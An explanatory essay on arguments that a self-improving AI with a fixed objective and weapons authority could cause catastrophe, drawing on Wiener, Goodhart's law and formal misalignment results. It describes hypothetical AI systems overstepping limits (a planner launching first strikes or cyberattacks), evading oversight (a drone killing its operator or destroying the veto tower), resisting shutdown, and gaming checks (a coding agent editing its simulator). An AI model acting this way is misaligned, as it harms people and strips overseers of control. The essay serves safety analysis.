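# Self-improving AI with a fixed objective and control over weapons: the arguments about catastrophic risk

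## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

One argument about catastrophic risk from AI concerns a system that pursues a fixed objective, can improve itself, and controls weapons or the equipment that launches them. Proponents argue that such a system could cause a catastrophe while working exactly as its builders designed it. The argument combines older worries that machines may pursue badly chosen goals too well and that governments may hand nuclear decisions to machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, connected these worries early on through the example of a machine that learns to win a war game. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a survey of AI dangers, also warns of powerful systems that optimise a flawed objective to an extreme degree, and notes that military leaders have discussed giving AI decisive control over nuclear silos.

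An invented system makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose a nuclear-armed state builds a defence planner, and its programmers tell it to maximise the chance that no enemy missile lands on home territory in the next 24 hours. The planner can rewrite its own planning software, and it has a connection to the state's launch systems. It looks at the actions open to it and picks the action *a* that gives the highest value of

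P(no enemy missile lands on home territory in the next 24 hours | *a*).

Here is an example with made-up numbers. On a quiet day, the planner puts the chance of an enemy attack at 1 in 10,000, so waiting scores 99.99%. Striking the enemy's missiles first would leave a 5% chance that one survives and lands in retaliation, so striking scores 95%, and the planner waits. In a crisis, its estimate of an enemy attack rises to 20%. Waiting now scores 80% and striking still scores 95%, so the planner strikes. Neither score counts the people who would die in the enemy's country or anything that happens after hour 24.

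### Optimisers, objectives and proxies

The planner is an optimiser, meaning a system that searches among possible actions for the one that scores highest on some measure, called its objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, which requires the system itself to do the searching and to contain an explicit representation of the objective. Under this definition, whether something is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not qualify, because its designer did the searching. Planning algorithms qualify because they search through possible plans and keep those that score well.

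Training can also produce an optimiser with an objective that nobody wrote. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to head for doors or for red things, and no one could tell which from its success in those mazes. The invented planner is a simpler case, because it pursues exactly the objective its programmers wrote. The argument is supposed to hold even under this assumption, which favours the programmers.

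The objective given to a system is a proxy for what its designers want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the true reward function *r\**, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, from the proxy reward function *r̂*, which the agent maximises. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. These changes raise the agent's score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

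Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. The planner's objective is consequentialist because it gives a day without missiles the same score whether that day resulted from diplomacy or an attack.

A fixed objective stays the same when circumstances change or when the people in charge change their minds. If the two governments sign a peace treaty, the planner will revise its estimates, because the treaty is evidence about what the enemy will do, but it will go on maximising the same probability. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes optimising a fixed, known objective as the standard model of AI since the field began. He expects the model to become untenable in real-world use because people find it so hard to specify objectives completely and correctly, and he proposes machines that remain uncertain about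 the true objective.

A narrow objective counts only a few of the things people care about. "Narrow AI" is a separate idea and means AI with a limited range of skills, such as a chess program. Turchin and Denkenberger point out in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that such a system can still be superhuman within its one domain. A system that can write software, forecast wars and negotiate is not narrow AI, but it may still have a narrow objective, and its wide range of skills then gives it more ways to pursue that objective.

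### Advising, seeking approval and acting alone

The danger of the planner's choice depends on what must happen before it leads to a launch. If the planner only advises, it ranks options for officers, who make the decision. A state could instead let the planner decide and prepare the order, but require a person's approval before any weapon can fire. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain as keeping humans the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers on lethal force. If the planner sends the order itself, it fits their definition of "autonomous" command and control, a system that executes operations without human input. In a 2024 response to the United Nations, the US government objected that the term "human in the loop" obscures what autonomous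 platforms are, since many platforms in common use already involve minimal human interaction.

Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of a weapon. It differs from the technical ability to fire one, since a missile crew may have the equipment but lack the authority. For people, the United States also distinguishes sharply between authority and advice. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, notes that General John Hyten said at his confirmation hearing that the commander of US Strategic Command gives advice, while the President has the authority to order a launch.

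When a machine gives the advice, the line between advice and decision may blur. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machines, and expects it to be worst when time is short and the facts are ambiguous. An officer with a few minutes to decide and one recommendation on the screen may approve whatever the planner proposes.

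### From warning to order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to receive warning, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it in mid-course. The assessment of a possible attack draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If the sensors indicate an attack, the President joins an emergency call with the defence secretary and the most senior military commanders, who describe the attack and the options. Only the President can authorise nuclear use. He chooses a prepared plan or, if time permits, asks for another. He then identifies himself with unique codes and transmits the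 order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons for launch.

All this has to happen quickly if the weapons are to launch before the attack arrives. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), said that land-based missiles would fire two minutes after an order for immediate response and submarine missiles 15 minutes after it, and that there is no way to reverse the order.

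The system has to meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy call "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. The planner's objective contains nothing that corresponds to "never". It penalizes an unauthorized launch only if that launch makes an enemy missile more likely to land within the day.

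### The argument in six premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The objective leaves out things that matter.
2. Greater capability makes the omission more harmful.
3. The system gains, by its own measure, from staying in operation and from acquiring power.
4. Self-improvement raises the system's capability faster than people can check it.
5. The system holds authority over weapons, or can obtain it.
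6. Access controls, the technical and procedural barriers that decide who or what may give a valid order or operate a weapon, do not stop it.

The conclusion is that the system causes a catastrophe.

The planner satisfies premise 1 by construction. The quiet-day numbers also illustrate premise 2. The planner held back only because there was a 5% chance that an enemy missile would survive a first strike. If it finds a better way to disarm the enemy and that chance falls to 1 in 100,000, striking scores 99.999%, which beats the 99.99% for holding back. The planner then attacks on a day when nothing is wrong, which a less capable planner would not have done. Marklund and colleagues reach a general version of this result. Under the conditions they set out, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the risk comes from extraordinary competence.

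Premise 3 rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, the planner has a reason to avoid being switched off at noon because it could not then stop a missile at six. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* extends this thesis, arguing that an AI with unbounded goals would seek the means to defeat its rivals, even if its original goals were benevolent. The argument is about goals without limits in space or time, or at least goals that cover the whole Earth. The planner's objective covers one country for one day, so it is less obvious that the planner would gain much from accumulating power.

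Self-improvement, in premise 4, means that a system raises its own capability, or builds a more capable successor, with little or no human work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains a strong form of the claim: a system that discovers fundamental improvements to its algorithms could become superintelligent within weeks, and safety measures would go out of date faster than people could replace them. This forecast could be wrong about how fast the system would improve or how fast people could replace the safety measures. The argument also depends on the system's old objective surviving each rewrite. When a system prevents changes to its current objective, including in its successors, this is called goal preservation.

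Premise 5 holds if a government delegates the launch decision to the planner in advance, or if the planner acquires control that nobody gave it. The second case depends heavily on premise 6. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues for that premise in general terms, because a sufficiently advanced AI might treat any control mechanism as an obstacle and get around it. This establishes a motive for evading controls, but not whether the planner could defeat a particular lock or procedure.

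Writers also use "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. Turchin and Denkenberger, in their classification, reserve it for human extinction or the end of civilisation. Marklund and colleagues use it for any performance below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than what an agent with no information about the world or its designer's wishes could achieve. A nuclear strike that destroyed several cities could easily meet the second definition without meeting the first.

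### A weaker version

Not all six premises are necessary. In the crisis example, the planner chose to strike while running the software it started with, so premise 4 is unnecessary. If the government has already delegated launch authority, the planner doesn't need to seek power or resist shutdown, so premise 3 is unnecessary too. Premise 6 then follows almost automatically, because a control that checks whether an order comes from an authorised source will let the planner's order through unless it also requires a person to agree. Premise 2 can be weakened to the claim that the planner is capable enough to carry out its plan. The scenario then requires only a system whose objective leaves out too much, and which has adequate skill and authority that people gave it.

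Turchin and Denkenberger make a similar point in their chapter on military AI. They list five functions that an advanced military system might have: strategic planning, direct control of forces, nuclear deterrence, weapons manufacture and cyberweapons. They say each could fail catastrophically even without uncontrolled self-improvement. They also complain that Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, has become such a cliché that people underestimate the danger from powerful military AI that never improves itself.

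Some accounts of AI failure describe false alarms, in which a system mistakes a fault for an attack. These belong to a separate argument, because a system with that false belief would be dangerous with almost any objective. The planner in this scenario could launch even if all its beliefs about missiles were correct, because launching could serve its objective.

The weaker version depends on a government choosing to delegate the launch decision, which current US policy forbids. The stronger version allows for a planner that nobody authorised, but it needs an explanation of how the planner gets past the controls.

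### Which parts exist

An AI that combines self-improvement, a fixed objective and control over weapons is hypothetical, and no state has publicly acknowledged building one. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, or that anyone had yet fielded a true self-learning system. He still expected AI to enter neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and decision aids, and to influence nuclear decisions through them.

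The parts of the scenario exist to different degrees. Optimisers with fixed objectives and imperfect proxies are common. Self-improvement exists in part. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, its model Claude generated more than 80% of the code merged into its codebases, although people still had to review the code and this had become a bottleneck. Machine authority over nuclear launch has the least evidence of existing. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that most upgrades in the current US nuclear modernisation replace analogue equipment with digital, without necessarily adding machine learning or advanced automation. She thinks the exceptions are likely to be in early warning, the integration of intelligence data, and nuclear planning.

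## Narrow objectives in war

Premise 1 is that the objective leaves out things that matter. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that this could easily happen with a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war. He started from a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The program scored each legal move by adding up weighted quantities, such as pieces gained and mobility, and played the move with the highest score. It also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to match winning play more closely. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

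Wiener thought it likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, and weapons change so quickly that the lessons would be out of date. It would have to learn from war games, as staff officers do, and it would learn whatever policy wins under the games' scoring rules. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

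### The Monkey's Paw

In checkers the problem doesn't arise, because winning by the rules is all that a player wants. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener compared learning machines used for other tasks to the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. They wish for their son back, hear a knock at the door that night, and use the last wish to send the ghost away. The paw grants exactly what they ask for, and the wish for money didn't include the condition that their son stay alive.

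Wiener expected a machine that learns to win a war game to be just as literal. It would pursue victory even if that meant "the extermination of your own side", unless the programmers had written survival into the definition of victory.

Wiener doubted that programmers would remember to do that, because nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. There are no experts in such a war, and people can only guess at the hunger, disease and collapse that would follow. Generals and missile companies also have a reason to guess low, since they would lose much of their purpose if nuclear war made no sense. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a nuclear war would kill 40 to 80 million American civilians and that the survivors could rebuild fairly quickly. His research also suggested that most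 Americans would accept between 10 and 60 million casualties. A programmer who took these numbers at face value could write a war game that counts a country as the winner even after it loses 40 million people.

Wiener's other reason concerned feedback. People rarely state a wish completely, and usually they don't need to. They take a step, compare the result with what they expected, and turn back if they dislike it. The couple in the story would have withdrawn their wish if they had seen how the money would arrive. People lose the chance to turn back when they can't inspect a machine until it has reached its goal. Wiener said that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle by which he could take over.

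The ability to stop a machine is not enough if the operator doesn't know when to use it. Wiener's 1960 article compares this to ataxia, in which a patient has healthy muscles but can't stand because he can't feel the position of his limbs. It also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The problem is much harder with nuclear missiles, because they arrive within half an hour and no one can recall them.

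In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called it "top-level foolishness" to program war games with artificial measures of success, because a computer could then technically win the war while destroying everything. He still wanted computers used in nuclear planning, to tell people what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and when not to push it.

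Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as his example, disagreed with him in *Science* a few months after the article. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. Samuel (1981) still thought that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. His reply is a reasonable objection to the idea of a machine that develops a will of its own and rebels, but a much weaker one to Wiener's war game, because a disastrous strike can itself be a subsidiary intention. The programmer asks for victory, and the strike follows by rules that the programmer wrote.

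### How the planner scores a first strike

The defence planner from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose that on a tense day it estimates a 3% chance of an enemy missile landing within its 24 hours if it holds fire, and a 1.5% chance if it strikes first. Holding fire scores 0.970 and striking scores 0.985. The planner strikes for a gain of 0.015, and would do so whether the strike killed 20,000 people abroad or 20 million.

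The programmers notice this in a simulation and add a penalty that subtracts 0.001 from the planner's score for every million people its weapons are expected to kill in the enemy's country. If the full strike would kill 20 million, its score drops to 0.965 and holding fire scores higher. Any penalty above 0.00075 per million would have been enough.

But the planner has other options. One is a smaller strike on missile fields near the border of an allied country. It would kill 2 million people in the enemy's country, and its fallout would drift over the border and kill 12 million in the allied country. Another is a cyberattack that cuts the enemy government off from its missile submarines for a little over a day. It kills nobody directly, but when the submarines regain contact in hour 30, the enemy orders them to launch. The table gives each action's score under the original objective and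 under two penalties, using the same invented numbers.

| Action | No penalty | Penalty for deaths in the enemy's country | Penalty for deaths in every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Full first strike | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Border strike | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.966 |
| Cyberattack on submarine links | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |

With no penalty, the planner chooses the full strike. After the first repair it chooses the border strike, because the formula still leaves out the allied country. The programmers then count the deaths that the planner's weapons cause anywhere, and the planner chooses the cyberattack. A heavier penalty would not help, since the cyberattack causes no deaths that the formula counts. The people who die in hour 30 are citizens of the planner's own country, so the result is very close to Wiener's victory on points.

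The programmers could extend the window from 24 hours to 30 days, and the planner would then count the submarines' missiles against the cyberattack. But the longer window also lowers the score for holding fire, because the enemy has 30 days in which to attack instead of one. Suppose holding fire now scores 0.940, while the full strike scores 0.970 before the penalty and 0.950 after it, so the full strike again scores higher. Raising the penalty to 0.01 per million deaths would lower the strike's score to 0.770, below that of holding fire. Someone would have to choose that penalty, however, and that means deciding how many foreign deaths a given reduction in risk at home is worth.

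### When an omission does harm

Russell (2014) claims in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that this is not obviously true. Extreme values are likely if the system has to push its target to a value that would never occur naturally. If the target only needs an ordinary value, the system may have no reason to disturb anything else.

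Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which the harm is certain. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but an AI system's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. Their example is an online content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome for the person sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the system's objective counts only revenue and engagement, it does best by raising each to about 7.1 and leaving the other two at zero. Its score then rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the person's total falls from 20 to about 14.1.

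They proved that whenever the robot's optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of the missing attributes were above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the objective does count, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising. Whether the person ends up badly off depends on two further conditions. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. When both hold, optimising the incomplete objective for long enough leaves the person worse off than any given level.

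The planner fits this model only partly, because foreign lives are not a resource that it converts into safety at home. When there is no threat, holding fire scores best, so the planner leaves everyone abroad alone even though its objective gives their lives no weight. The omission matters when the highest-scoring action harms what the objective leaves out. This is unusually likely in nuclear war, because missile fields and command posts may be near towns, fallout crosses borders, and an attacked country may retaliate. An incomplete objective is therefore much more dangerous in a nuclear planner than in a system that schedules aircraft maintenance.

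### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that had turned on its operator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator...* reproduces the society's account of his talk. In that account, the drone earned points in a simulation for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes told the drone not to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

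The story spread quickly, but it did not describe a real test. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and didn't need to in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023).

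To test that last remark, suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator will veto four of the strikes. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, while one that kills the operator first can destroy all ten sites and earn 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that total to 50, so obeying scores higher. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so a drone that does this can still destroy all ten sites and earn 100. The sequence Hamilton described therefore follows from the points, and it resembles the planner's move from one bad option to the next.

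These sums assume a drone that fires unless someone tells it to stop. If it needed approval before each strike, it would score nothing after killing the operator. The War Zone asked whether a system that needed human input before a strike could rewrite its own parameters. For a drone to learn by trial and error to attack its operator or the control tower, the simulation would need to include both as targets its weapons could hit, and the drone would have to try hitting them during training. The thought experiment can expose a bad scoring rule before anyone builds the drone, but it can't show whether a drone would learn to exploit the flaw in real training, how often that would happen, or whether engineers would use such a rule.

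The specialists interviewed for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue...* mostly took this view. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think the drone incident could have happened as described, and believed the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught the problem. Paul Scharre, who had worked on Pentagon policy for such weapons, said that learning systems often do surprising things, but rarely because they reach some higher understanding and turn on their controllers. More often, they follow directions literally or exploit a flaw in the reward. He gave the example of a program learning Tetris that paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. The Tetris program is better evidence than the drone because someone ran it, although what it did was harmless.

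### Can designers list what is missing?

The most natural objection is that designers can write the missing values into the objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) asks why the AI's goals couldn't include avoiding every behaviour that people would consider unacceptable.

There is a good deal to be said for trying. Designers don't have to list everything that people value, only the things that a high-scoring plan might damage. Armed forces already think about civilians, allies and fallout, and many simulated wars could bring out omissions that nobody thought of. Marklund and colleagues, whose formal results are about catastrophe, also say that most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature are benign and that changing the objective typically resolves them. (Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way the designers did not want.)

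However, designers learn about an omission from the objective by seeing what the system does, and with nuclear weapons they may not get a second attempt. Simulation gives them more attempts, but it tests only the consequences that someone put into the simulator. If the simulated war ends after 24 hours, no number of runs will show what the submarines do in hour 30. Wiener's point that people know the effects of nuclear war only by conjecture applies to the simulator as much as to the objective. He similarly thought fail-safe devices were useful only against dangers that people had already recognised.

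Designers could also forbid an action instead of giving it a bad score. The War Zone asked why the drone in Hamilton's story would merely lose points for attacking its own side, when geofencing or some other means could have blocked the attack. Unlike a penalty, a ban can't be outweighed by gains elsewhere. A ban on firing nuclear weapons first would rule out both strikes in the table, however much safety the planner predicted they would bring, but it would not rule out the cyberattack unless the designers had thought to include it. The designers could instead list the only actions the planner may take, such as raising an alert or aiming defensive interceptors. That would probably work, but a planner confined to those actions no longer has authority over nuclear weapons, so the designers have removed premise 5 and left the objective as narrow as before.

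Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two remedies that don't need a complete list. In the first, the robot has to leave every attribute that its objective doesn't mention unchanged. Within their model, any gain in the robot's score is then a real gain for the person. But the robot has to know what the unmentioned attributes are to leave them alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Applied strictly to the planner, the rule would forbid every nuclear strike, including retaliation, because no strike leaves everything else unchanged.

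The second remedy is to update the objective regularly. At each interval, the person checks the state of the world and either switches the robot off or gives it a new objective covering the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for the person to react. The remedy is a mathematical version of Wiener's remark that people correct their wishes along the way, and, as he warned, it fails when the machine acts before they can. A recommendation system can change a website gradually while its owners check the results every week, but a nuclear strike is a single large change, and the person couldn't revise the objective until after the missiles had landed.

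### Bounding the objective

Another answer is to limit the objective in time and scope. An unbounded goal, such as keeping the country safe from attack forever, always leaves the system more to do. A bounded goal ends at some point, covers a limited area, or counts as achieved once the result is good enough. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes that self-improving agents may give themselves a new subgoal without the owner's approval only if it stays within the existing goals, adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria, is limited in time or budget, and is reversible.

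Limits on an objective remove some dangers. A planner whose objective ends at midnight gains little from a ten-year weapons programme or from controlling another continent, so Turchin and Denkenberger's argument about AI seeking military power doesn't easily apply to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that AI systems have an incentive to count human override as a drawback, concedes that its argument applies only where goals persist. If advanced AI arrives as separate services that each finish a task and keep no goal afterwards, there is much less reason to worry about it accumulating power. Whether today's models have a single settled objective is a separate question.

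The planner, however, already has a bounded objective and still strikes. Its 24-hour limit restricts which events count towards the score, but its weapons affect people long after hour 24 and far beyond the home territory. The limit created the cyberattack problem, because a missile in hour 30 did not affect the score. Restarting the planner every morning would not fix this, since each day's run could delay the danger until the next day. Of the conditions in the proposal for self-improving agents, reversibility would help most here. A nuclear launch cannot be reversed, but it could easily satisfy a limit on time or budget, because it can be over within an hour and costs very little compared with what it destroys.

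Even within 24 hours, a system that maximises a probability always has a reason to raise it further. Designers could instead build a satisficer, which stops looking once an option is good enough. *The Veto Variable* notes that such an agent may never have a reason to count human override as a cost. Suppose the planner accepts any score of 0.95 or more and prefers the least drastic option that qualifies. On the tense day, holding fire scores 0.970, so the planner holds fire. This is an improvement, and it required no list of everything people value. In the crisis from the previous section, though, waiting scored only 0.80 and striking scored 0.95. Only the strike qualifies, so the satisficer launches. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would prevent that launch but not one in a slightly worse crisis.

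*The Veto Variable* also mentions quantilisation, which limits how hard a system searches. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what experienced officers tend to do. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was originally. If officers in the planner's position would order a first strike one time in a million, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% would order one at most once in 10,000 decisions. That limit holds even if the objective leaves out every foreign life, but it depends on how rarely the officers would strike, and nobody has data on what officers do in a nuclear war. A planner that decided once a day and struck at that maximum rate would have about a 3.6% chance of launching within a year.

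## Why greater capability can make a fixed objective more dangerous

A bad objective does little harm in a system that is too weak to pursue it. Premise 2 is that the harm grows as the system becomes more capable. In the earlier example, the defence planner attacked on a quiet day because it had a better way of disarming the enemy. That example is invented and proves little, but several researchers have tried to work out when the pattern holds in general.

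### Goodhart's law

Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern later turned the remark into the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a government can learn something about its schools from exam results. If it starts to fund schools by those results, teachers drill pupils for the exam and the results become less informative.

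An AI system's target is a proxy for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that early in training, a high proxy reward usually goes with real quality. In 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which *The Veto Variable* summarises, the proxy score kept rising with more optimisation while "true" performance peaked and then fell. A fixed reward model stood in for human judges in measuring true performance, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of what people would have thought.

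The fall doesn't always happen. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a plan's score as its true value plus an error, and ask what plans with very high scores are worth. If values and errors follow independent bell curves with variances of 4 and 1, plans that score above 10 are worth about 8 on average, and plans that score above 100 are worth about 80. Choosing plans with higher scores therefore still leads to better plans on average, even though the scores overstate their value.

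Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which huge errors are much more common than huge values, and the largest errors tend to occur in the least valuable plans. In one version, the average plan is worth 1, but plans that score above 10 are worth about 0.14 on average, and plans that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001, so a more thorough search finds worse plans. Nobody knows which case a war planner would resemble, and they call for measurements of how common such errors are in real applications.

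### A proxy and a perfect maximiser

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to specify for a very capable system to be safe. In their model, an outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as every message and sensor reading that the system ever receives. The true reward *r\** assigns each outcome a value from −1 to 1. The designer writes a proxy reward *r̂* before the system learns about its environment, and never revises it.

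The system then learns exactly how its environment works, so it knows the probability of every outcome under every policy (a complete plan of what to do in each situation). It carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The average true reward that results is V̂, and the theorems are about how low V̂ will be.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing V̂ with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is what the best policy achieves when it is chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The primordial value, V̄, is what results when a system with full knowledge of the environment maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with such a reward might rearrange the world to suit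 an arbitrary pattern in its camera images. They therefore expect V̄ to be close to zero and far below V₀.

They place a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call any average performance below it catastrophic. If V† is close to V₀, a "catastrophe" may mean only that the designer would have been better off leaving the system idle.

### How much the designer has to specify

Theorem 1 concerns a system that stays at or above the threshold. Under assumptions discussed below, its proxy must satisfy

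I(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ (1 / p) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

- I(*r\**; *r̂*) is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy: the number of bits that the proxy carries about what the designer wants. If the designer conveys the objective in a message of *k* bits, it can't exceed *k*.
- p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a system that understands its environment could bring it about. The expected attainability averages this over all the environments that the designer considers possible.
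- V† is the safety threshold and V̄ the primordial value. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the system maximises the unrelated reward.
- Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two coins are. For coins with probabilities x and y, it equals x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The KL factor reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the system will be able to reach. Marklund and colleagues give a simplified example. Suppose every outcome carries one of 1,000 labels, and only outcomes with one particular label will be attainable. If the designer describes a single safe outcome, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will be attainable. To be safe whichever label that turns out to be, the proxy must identify a safe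 outcome for each of the 1,000 labels.

Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. If every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, this means that about one outcome in 2,700 is good. The KL factor is then

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

| Highest expected attainability | Information the proxy must carry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits, or about 290 bytes |
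| 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.33 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes |

The planner's objective, written as an English sentence in the first section, takes fewer than 700 bits, which is too few if no outcome is more attainable than 1 in 300. But a government could easily write 290 kilobytes about what it wants from a war planner, since that is only the length of a short novel in plain text. Few people could write 290 gigabytes. A reward learned from people's choices between two options gains at most one bit from each choice, so reaching 290 gigabytes would take more than two trillion choices.

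The conclusion therefore depends mostly on attainability. Making outcomes a hundred times less attainable multiplies the information requirement by a hundred, whereas making V̄ + σ̄/2 a hundred times smaller would raise the KL factor only from 2.33 to 5.6 bits. A proxy with less information than the theorem's minimum leads to catastrophe, but one with more may still be unsafe, because the extra information may be about the wrong things.

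Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for their coding agent. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the KL factor counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. For this factor to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of ten trillion. This is conceivable, since nearly every random string of log entries is gibberish, but the number is based on intuition about the example, not on the theorem.

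*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* introduces a related line of work that uses game theory and complexity theory to prove lower bounds on how much information agents must exchange before they agree.

 Unlike Theorem 1, the framework in that post also allows for agents with limited computing power.

### Whether good outcomes are attainable

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is plainly false of human preferences. People who are content with today's world would also be content with the same world plus one more sheep. Under the assumption, however, the value of the world with the extra sheep would be unrelated to the value of today's world.

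Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in Theorem 2. They group outcomes into cells so that all the outcomes in a cell have the same reward, while the rewards of different cells are still independent. The designer now has to identify safe cells, and p becomes the highest expected attainability of any cell. They argue that grouping outcomes needn't help much. In an environment without chance, if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no more attainable than each outcome in it.

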